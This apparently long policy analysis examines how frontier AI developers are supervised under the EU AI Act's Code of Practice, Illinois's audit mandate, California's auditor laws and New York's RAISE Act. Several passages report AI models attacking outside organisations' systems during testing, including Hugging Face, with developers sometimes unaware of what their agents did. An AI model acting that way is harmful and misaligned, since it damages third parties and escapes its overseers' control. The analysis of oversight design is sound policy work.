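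The Commission doesn't have to accept an auditor's opinion. It can question the auditors, appoint its own experts and open an investigation, as it had done 19 times by the end of 2025. The supervisory fee can pay for consultants to study a particular service, including its audits. But the Act created no body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' working papers regularly, so the Commission is more likely to discover a careless audit when it happens to investigate the same subject itself.

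With so few AI developers, a supervisor could choose the auditors and add their cost to its fee. Five appointments a year would be manageable, and auditors who wanted more work would have to satisfy the supervisor rather than the developer. The fee would then need a different cap from the EU's, or profitable developers would pay for their competitors' audits as well as their own. Illinois, which is about to require audits of large AI developers, will also have to decide who chooses the auditor.

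## The EU AI Act: common documentation and a small supervisory office

The European Commission supervises AI developers as well as online platforms. Its AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models can describe the risks of those models in a common set of documents, which all go to this office, where only about 40 staff work on AI safety.

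### Two levels of duty

Under the AI Act, a company that puts a model on the EU market is its provider. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU also needs a representative there, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

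The provider of a model with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities, has further duties. The provider must notify the Commission of the model, test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties also apply to open-source models. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, and has no revenue test.

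The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the rules published by a non-profit. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urge the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to identify the leading models. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

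### One form for three kinds of reader

In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts. Providers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act, although *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk.

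The transparency chapter comes with a standard form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, covering a model's design, intended uses, training data and energy consumption. Many answers are dates, numbers or ticked boxes, and the recommended lengths of the written answers total about 3,000 words. Boxes beside each item show which readers it is for: the AI Office, national authorities, or "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products.

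| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the model's weights) | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computation used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| How the provider obtained its data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

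A provider can therefore keep one record and give each reader a different part of it. Downstream companies get their part without asking. If they need more to understand the model or comply with the law, the provider normally has 14 days to supply it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. National authorities must request theirs through the AI Office, which could spare a provider from answering the same question in many countries.

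The AI Office doesn't automatically receive the completed forms. To compare how 30 providers collect their data, it would have to ask each one, state a legal basis and purpose, and request only the items it strictly needed. Providers must keep old versions of the forms for ten years after a model goes on the market, so officials can still check what a company wrote at the time.

### The safety framework and the model report

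The safety chapter requires two main documents. The first, the safety framework, describes how the company manages risk across all its models. For each serious risk it sets tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and outlines the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It also estimates when the company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. The Code names four risks that every provider must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

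The provider must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. At least once a year, it must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

In the model report, the provider explains why it considers a particular model's risks acceptable, what would change its mind, how it tested the model and what the tests found. The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the office does not have to approve it. If the office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter version first. The public may therefore be using a model before officials have finished reading about its risks.

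For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers entered and how the model responded. If 5% of the examples revealed a flaw in the test, a sample of five would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and 59 examples would raise the chance to 95%. But the provider draws the sample, and the clause doesn't require proof that it is random.

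Providers must update a model report when something seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months. According to the European Commission, providers send frameworks, model reports and incident reports to the AI Office through one secure platform.

### Reusing an earlier assessment

Some of the Code's clauses reduce only the amount of writing. A provider can refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, or cover several models in one report if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the provider can skip some of the testing, which saves more work.

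A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison with the new model is made separately for each risk and has three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
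- the new model scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- the provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

Suppose a provider has completed the full assessment for a large model, A, and now wants to release B, a smaller model with extra training on code. The scores are invented.

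| Test | Model A | Model B | Can B rely on A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80 | 74 | Needed for every risk |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 62 | 55 | Yes |
| Loss of control | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| Cyber offence | 58 | 66 | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 51 | 50 | Yes |

If the other two conditions also hold, the provider needs outside evaluators only for cyber offence. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If outside evaluators spent that long on each risk, the clause would reduce their work on B from 80 team-days to 20.

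The provider still has to report on B. It can refer to A's report for anything that hasn't changed, such as how the company protects its weights. It must describe B, give B's test results, justify the comparison with A and explain why it considers the higher cyber risk acceptable.

Any mistake in the assessment of A carries over to B, much as an error in a shared loan review affects every bank that holds the loan. If A stops qualifying as a reference, perhaps because users find a way around its biological safeguards, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped for B. A provider could release a new model in that time. The provider must act sooner if it learns that B's risks have become unacceptable.

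The clause mostly saves work on smaller and cheaper versions of a provider's models. It saves little on the provider's most powerful new model, which will usually outscore everything the company has already assessed. This is a sensible division because it frees outside evaluators to work on models nobody has tested before.

A provider can also use another company's model as the reference. The Code presumes the provider knows that model well enough if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. So a provider can't rely on OpenAI's assessment just because its own model does worse on public tests. The clause probably best suits providers that adapt a model with public weights, provided the original developer has also disclosed enough about how it trained and tested the model.

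The Code also exempts a model from its security measures if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Smaller companies can put less detail in their model reports, to the extent that their size makes this necessary, and can make one board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee, but they still have to assess the risks. They can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations, which may matter more to them than a shorter report. They can also start from a free safety framework template, based mainly on the Code, from METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models.

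### Outside evaluators

Unless a model is similarly safe, its provider must have both its own staff and independent outsiders evaluate it. If the provider searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without outside evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception could become important if many providers need the same few specialists at once.

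The evaluators need good security and expertise in the risk, and they must commit to keeping commercial secrets. They must not depend on the provider financially, so a small firm that earned most of its income from one provider would presumably not qualify. The provider still chooses them and must explain its choice in the model report.

After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can't retaliate if they publish unwelcome findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

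These evaluators test models, whereas the auditors of large online platforms check the company's compliance. The Code calls for outside assurance about how a company manages risk only "as appropriate", so checking whether a developer follows its own framework falls mainly to the developer's yearly review and the AI Office. Officials can't leave this checking to auditors, although they can do so to some extent under the Digital Services Act.

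### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

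Companies that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duties but must show in their own way that they meet them. For example, a company could write a risk report in its own format and list the evidence for each duty in Article 55, the part of the Act on systemic risk. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Code seems to serve as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

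The Commission says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The AI Office probably saves time too, because it can compare reports section by section when they follow the same structure. When a company uses its own format, officials first have to work out which passage answers which question.

### Powers to demand, test and fine

Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

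A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Even with a 15% chance of detection, the fine would outweigh a gain of up to €90 million from breaking the rules. Under New York's limit for a first violation, the equivalent figure is $150,000. Actual EU fines will depend on how serious the violation is and how long it lasts, so few are likely to reach the maximum.

The AI Office had already spent a year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. This resembles bank supervision, where examiners settle most questions with the firm informally.

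The AI Office has narrower access to developers than a bank supervisor has to banks. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the developer of the underlying model. For the models themselves, Mondaq describes only evaluations, corrective measures and requests for information. No EU official works inside a developer the way the NRC's resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants.

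About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe. They can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which has met for the first time, and on Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who has become the office's lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if the panel needs it for its own work.

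The European Commission reports that the AI Office also invited bids for technical help on AI safety, including one contract for evaluating agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A regulation in force since August 10, 2026, sets out how the Commission appoints independent experts and obtains access to a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Contractors can fill gaps in expertise faster than a government can hire, but permanent staff still have to decide what to test and whether the results are good enough.

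### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright law and what data they had used. These companies had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

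The first requests probably went out on August 24, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq gives August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported on them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission publicly confirmed on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

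Using two sets of questions was a sensible way to divide a small staff's time. Officials can write a standard request once and send it to 30 companies, and many of the answers will be easy to check, such as whether a company has published its training summary. Detailed safety questions take specialists much longer to write and assess, so it makes sense to send them to only a few developers.

The selection also gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the standard request went to those that had stayed out of the informal dialogues. But a developer could use the dialogues to put off formal questions. The Act provides for fines if a company gives false or incomplete answers to a formal request, and statements made informally may not carry the same risk.

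In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients of the first requests, according to finanzen.at's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models attacked other organisations' systems during testing. The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on November 6. It asked how many such incidents had happened, which occurred in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

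Under the Code, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had sent incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. Officials had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A reporting deadline doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. But a supervisor could ask each developer for a complete list of its incidents every month, so that officials didn't have to compile one from separate reports.

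The Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Code covers risks during development as well as after release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law. In November, Virkkunen was still describing formal investigations as a possible next step.

### Is the office too small?

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter want 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The table divides these numbers by the 5 to 15 providers the drafters had in mind.

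| Staff | Per provider, if 5 | Per provider, if 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (working on AI safety in 2026) | 8 | 2.7 |
| 100 (drafters' proposal) | 20 | 6.7 |
| 160 (Pour Demain's proposal, covering more tasks) | 32 | 10.7 |

The New York Fed has had about 21 people for each of its largest banks. The AI Office could reach that ratio only with far more staff and very few providers. The table also overstates the office's staff per provider, because some of the 40 must spend time on work that isn't specific to one provider, such as guidance and test methods.

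SaferAI, a research group among the critics that signed an open letter calling for firm use of the new powers, thinks regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years.

A rough calculation supports concentrating on a few providers. Suppose a team of four officials spends 20 working days testing a model for each of the Code's four risks. Testing one model a year from each of five providers would take 400 team-days, or the full-time work of about seven people. Fifteen providers would require about 22 people, more than half of the 40, and this doesn't include the work of reading frameworks or following up incidents.

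While officials concentrate on the most prominent providers, another could release a dangerous model. Standard requests and the complaint and whistleblower channels that the Commission opened in 2026 offer some protection by bringing in information about other companies at little cost. Officials would still need enough spare time to act on it.

Even with a short list, the office looks understaffed. Any list of leading developers would include OpenAI and Anthropic, yet in November the Commission still didn't know how many incidents they had had. Better reporting would have helped, and so would a few more officials who knew each company well. The drafters argue that the quality of recruits matters as much as their number. They point to the UK's AI Security Institute, which hired experts from leading developers by approaching them directly, paying technical staff much more than government usually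 does, and making offers quickly.

The office also enforces rules on AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and on systems offered by the provider of the underlying model. The AI Act doesn't impose a supervisory fee on developers like the one large platforms pay, so hiring more staff would require more public money.

More staff would not remove the political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most leading AI developers are also American, and even after establishing every fact about a violation, officials would still have to decide whether to impose a penalty.

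## Illinois and California: audits by private firms under state rules

The EU's AI Office checks developers mostly with its own staff and contractors. Illinois is giving much of that work to private auditors, and from 2028 every large frontier developer must hire one each year. California has passed rules for AI auditors but doesn't yet require developers to hire one. In both states the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as online platforms do in the EU. But an auditor of frontier developers may have only about five possible clients.

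### The clause California dropped

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on publication. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the threat is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the Governor of California (2025).

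An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the clause to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislators dropped a similar clause.

An outsider can compare a developer's framework with its system card and notice that a promised test is missing, but can't check how or when staff ran the tests. Without auditors, California has to rely on whistleblowers and on whatever the attorney general can obtain in an investigation.

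### What an auditor will check in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The X Radio reported that lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets after groups including Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Anthropic raised concerns.

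The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year;
- publish a transparency report with each new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
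- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The audit required by the Act is narrower than Skadden suggests in describing it as covering the Act's obligations generally. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protection of whistleblowers are in separate sections, 15 and 20. An auditor will still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to cover this, but doesn't have to check whether each report reached the state on time. That check would be fairly easy and probably useful, given the European Commission's trouble getting a full count of incidents.

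Suppose a framework requires a safety committee to approve every release after reading the test results. The auditor could list the year's releases, compare the dates of the tests, committee minutes and launches, and ask members whether they could have stopped a launch. The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority.

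The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants developed such standards for financial accounts, and they offer little guidance on how to audit a test for biological risks. The EU's rules for platform audits require reasonable assurance and representative samples, but the Act doesn't set a minimum number of records or a level of confidence, so one auditor could read ten files and another a thousand. The report must describe the auditor's methods, so readers could tell the difference unless the company redacts that part.

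Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions are understandable for details of weapons tests or security systems, but they also mean that an auditor's files may contain little evidence. Nobody could then check the audit later in the way the PCAOB checks the work of accounting firms.

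Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. They can request access to the report, but the redactions still apply, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does. The Act exempts any unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to have some, but no clause clearly requires a developer to provide one.

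Illinois law requires developers to have a framework from the same day it requires them to hire an auditor, so an auditor working in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the framework to examine. A first audit late in the year would be more informative.

A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $2 million, paying the first penalty would be cheaper. But the missing report would be obvious, and the embarrassment might cost a large developer more than the audit or the penalty.

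Illinois also charges each large frontier developer a pro rata share of the estimated cost of administering the Act in the current year and of any deficit from earlier years. The state's own costs should be modest, because the audits shift much of the cost of examining each firm (v in the earlier formula) from the supervisor to the developer. But officials give up some control, since they don't decide how many hours an auditor spends or which records to open.

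### Whether a framework is good enough

An auditor can confirm that a developer follows its framework without learning whether the framework is good. Suppose one developer promises "appropriate" testing for biological risks, gives each model a short multiple-choice quiz and files the results. Another promises a month-long trial with biologists for every model but finishes one trial four days after the model's release. An Illinois auditor would probably report a deviation only at the second developer, even though it tests its models far better.

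Compliance audits therefore give companies a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. Illinois does only a little to prevent this. A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, but the company sets its own thresholds. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

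To judge whether a framework is adequate, an auditor needs a standard that the company didn't write and enough scientific knowledge to tell whether a test would catch a dangerous model. According to a State Assembly analysis, a draft of California's SB 813 defined an audit as either a check on compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no such standard, but California still has separate rules for compliance audits and risk assessments.

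The distinction also affects costs. Accountants and lawyers could do much of a compliance audit, because it consists largely of comparing dates, minutes and logs with written promises. Assessing a framework's adequacy requires people who could design the tests themselves, most of whom probably work for developers or a few specialist evaluators. A compliance audit is still useful, because even a demanding framework does little good if staff skip tests to meet a deadline.

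### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

An auditor can't check its own earlier work, such as a testing system it designed for the developer. It also can't assign people to an audit if they had material responsibility for the same subject at the developer in the previous 12 months. With five developers, an expert who has just left one could still audit the other four, so this rule removes few people from the pool. The rule doesn't cover shares the expert may still own in a former employer, which would give that person an interest in how its rivals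 do. A general ban on conflicting interests might cover them.

Audit staff can't discuss a job with the developer while they are working on its audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no waiting period. This omission is significant because hopes of a job at KPMG played a part in the leak of the PCAOB's inspection lists.

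The audit report must describe its limits, including gaps in the auditor's access, so that readers could learn whether a developer withheld something important. Auditors must keep the evidence for their conclusions for at least ten years, which would help investigators reconstruct what an auditor knew before an accident. This requirement could be hard to reconcile with the Illinois rule that lets developers forbid copying. An auditor who wanted one audit to serve both states would have to agree with the developer on where to keep the evidence.

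Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. This arrangement spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but the board presumably has little experience with AI.

Registration fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were $600,000 a year and 12 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000, which a small non-profit might find hard to afford. But the register covers audits of many kinds of AI system, so many more auditors could share the cost.

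California's AB 1405 has detailed rules for auditors but doesn't require developers to have audits, and no frontier developer currently has to hire the auditors it covers. The auditor has to give the report only to the company. Illinois currently requires developers to hire auditors but barely regulates them. AB 1405 probably won't apply to Illinois audits, because auditors register by listing the California laws under which they work.

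### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 creates a more select group of auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency can approve auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors apply, what they must show and how it will suspend those that fall short. That deadline applies to the criteria, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so the first approvals could come later.

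The scheme is voluntary for developers. A developer can hire an IVO at a reasonable market rate, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The audit would give the developer some protection in court. If someone sued over harm from its model, an audit under a standard identified through the scheme would be relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings about any developer.

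The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but they would be helping to write the criteria for their employers' auditors. Including competitors might help a little, since each company has a reason to object to a rule that suits only a rival, but the companies could still agree on criteria that are easy for all of them.

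Under SB 813, the agency should also, where practicable, accept an existing audit that satisfies substantially similar requirements. An Illinois audit report could probably serve as a base, because it already covers methods, deviations and internal controls, but the auditor would have to add a section on the model's risks.

### The governor's order and the November recommendations

On September 18, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster. The order followed the attacks by AI models on outside systems, including one by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Random Lengths News reported that the governor also asked for expert advice on two possible requirements. One would place an IVO inside each frontier developer for regular audits and evaluations. The other would require developers' frameworks, transparency reports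 and risk assessments to be verified against standards an IVO considers adequate.

The order didn't immediately require companies to do anything, and it gave the experts until November 16 to reply, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Continuing access had some support in the industry. A week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*.

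The agency published its recommendations in November after consulting four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who studies regulatory design. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would need sufficient access to the models, but wouldn't necessarily need staff inside the company.

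| | Illinois law | California law now | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | Yes, with continuing assessment |
| Standard | Section 10, including the company's own framework | State law; IVOs assess risks | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Developer | Possibly the state |
| State approval of auditors | None | Register by 2029; optional IVO status | Licence that the state can revoke |
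| What officials receive | Redacted report | No audit findings | Unredacted findings |

The recommendations would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, because a developer could no longer pass by writing itself an easy framework. Leaving the details to IVOs would also let tests change more quickly than regulations can. But two IVOs could turn the same standard into tests of very different difficulty, and a developer that can choose its IVO would have a reason to pick the one with the easier test. If California adopts this part of the plan, who selects the auditor will matter more.

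None of this is binding, and legislators can't introduce new bills until they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation.

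### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that its sponsors are rewriting, divides developers into tiers. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would undergo a yearly compliance audit. An IVO would continuously review those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

Counting spending as well as revenue changes who is covered. A new company with revenue of $100 million that spends $3 billion a year on AI would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company with revenue of $600 million and AI spending of $800 million would need one in Illinois but not under the bill. The federal test seems better at catching a developer that has raised a lot of money and trained a powerful model before selling much. The tiers also limit continuing review, which takes the most expert time, to the largest companies.

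If Congress passed the bill, Illinois could let a developer comply with the federal law instead of the state's, so that one audit served both governments. The Illinois General Assembly set several conditions for this, including that the federal law must require substantially equivalent or stricter audits. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment, although the Illinois audit does not cover the duty to report incidents.

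Other states may follow even if Congress doesn't act. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws were a sign of what other states would do.

### Auditors with very few clients

Suppose five developers hire three auditors, two of which have two clients each and one of which has a single client. If all the fees are equal, an auditor that loses a client loses half or all of its income from frontier developers. Losing the same fee might matter little to a large accounting firm, but that firm might also sell the developer tax or consulting services worth more than the audit. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

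Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reported. Even without a threat, an auditor who hopes to return next year might describe a serious failing as minor, or not ask for a document the company is reluctant to show.

A simple calculation shows when this pressure matters. Imagine an auditor who cares only about money and has found a serious failing. Reporting it may cost the auditor the client, while hiding it may lead to punishment if someone finds out. The auditor will report it if

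p × L > q × m × T,

where p is the chance that someone discovers the silence, L is what the auditor would then lose, q is the chance that the client leaves after a bad report, m is the yearly profit from the client and T is the number of years the auditor expects to keep it. Say that m is $1 million, T is five years, q is 30%, p is 5% and L is $10 million. Reporting the failing then costs $1.5 million on average and hiding it costs $0.5 million, so the auditor keeps quiet.

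The table changes one number at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the auditor report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Officials check audits, so p is 20% | $1.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The auditor can stay only one more year | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| The auditor could lose a valuable licence, so L is $40 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | Yes |
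| The state assigns auditors, so q is zero | $0 | $0.5 million | Yes |

Real auditors also have professional pride and a conscience, and many evaluators took up the work because they worry about AI. But neither state's current rules do much to change these numbers. Illinois doesn't license auditors, require anyone to inspect their work or limit how long they can serve one client. California can remove an auditor from its register, but must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem.

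The cost of running the models creates another kind of dependence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That figure doesn't include salaries. METR used the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The investigation therefore relied on a gift from the company under investigation, though this doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

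A law could require developers to provide such access free of charge, so that auditors wouldn't owe them a favour. The California recommendations would instead put a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service also meant to support safety testing. With so few developers paying, the surcharge might not raise much. If five developers each paid $4 million for their audits, a 5% surcharge would raise $1 million a year, enough for two and a half investigations like METR's. If developers could decide how much auditing to buy, the surcharge would also give them a reason to buy less.

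### Taking the choice away from developers

One of the California recommendations is that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Illinois will already be collecting pro rata fees from large developers, so it could also assign auditors and add the cost of the audits to those fees.

A developer could reasonably object to an auditor with poor security or close ties to a rival, so it would need some right of refusal. If only three auditors were qualified and the developer could reject one, it would still have considerable influence over the choice. Officials might also favour auditors who agree with them, or keep assigning work to a weak one because replacing it would be awkward. The developer could still hinder an auditor by producing documents slowly. Drawing the auditor by lot from those without a conflict would at least make favouritism harder.

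Rotating auditors would have the same drawback as rotating bank supervisors, and there might be no other eligible auditor to take over. If there are three auditors, and one helped design the developer's tests while another has just finished its turn, the third would face no competition on price.

Inspecting the auditors would probably be easier. With five audits a year, an official who spent 200 hours on each could re-examine all of them in 1,000 hours, about half a working year. But the official would need the full reports and the evidence behind them, and Illinois doesn't currently guarantee access to either.

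According to a California Legislature analysis, a business coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce raised a more basic objection to AB 1405 in 2025. It called the bill premature because comprehensive standards and qualified auditors were lacking. The final law partly addresses this by waiting until 2029 and not requiring any developer to have an audit. But the delay may not produce many auditors, because firms have little reason to hire scarce specialists before anyone has to buy audits.

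Illinois will test the objection in 2028, when every large frontier developer will need an auditor at about the same time. A sensible compromise would be to begin with compliance audits, which accountants can mostly do, and require outside judgements of adequacy only as more experts become available. Newsom's order to move faster leaves less time for this. If California licenses auditors before enough good ones exist, it will have to approve weak applicants or let one or two firms check nearly every developer. With so few firms, a problem that one of them tends to miss could go undetected across the industry.

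## New York: one office paid for by the developers it supervises

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates a state office to receive and review AI developers' reports. New York doesn't require developers to hire auditors, but large frontier developers must cover the office's costs in "pro rata shares". The Act doesn't specify what the shares must be proportional to. With about five companies sharing the costs, one of them could owe 20 times as much under one method as under another.

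### What developers must send

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table shows what the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to send the office.

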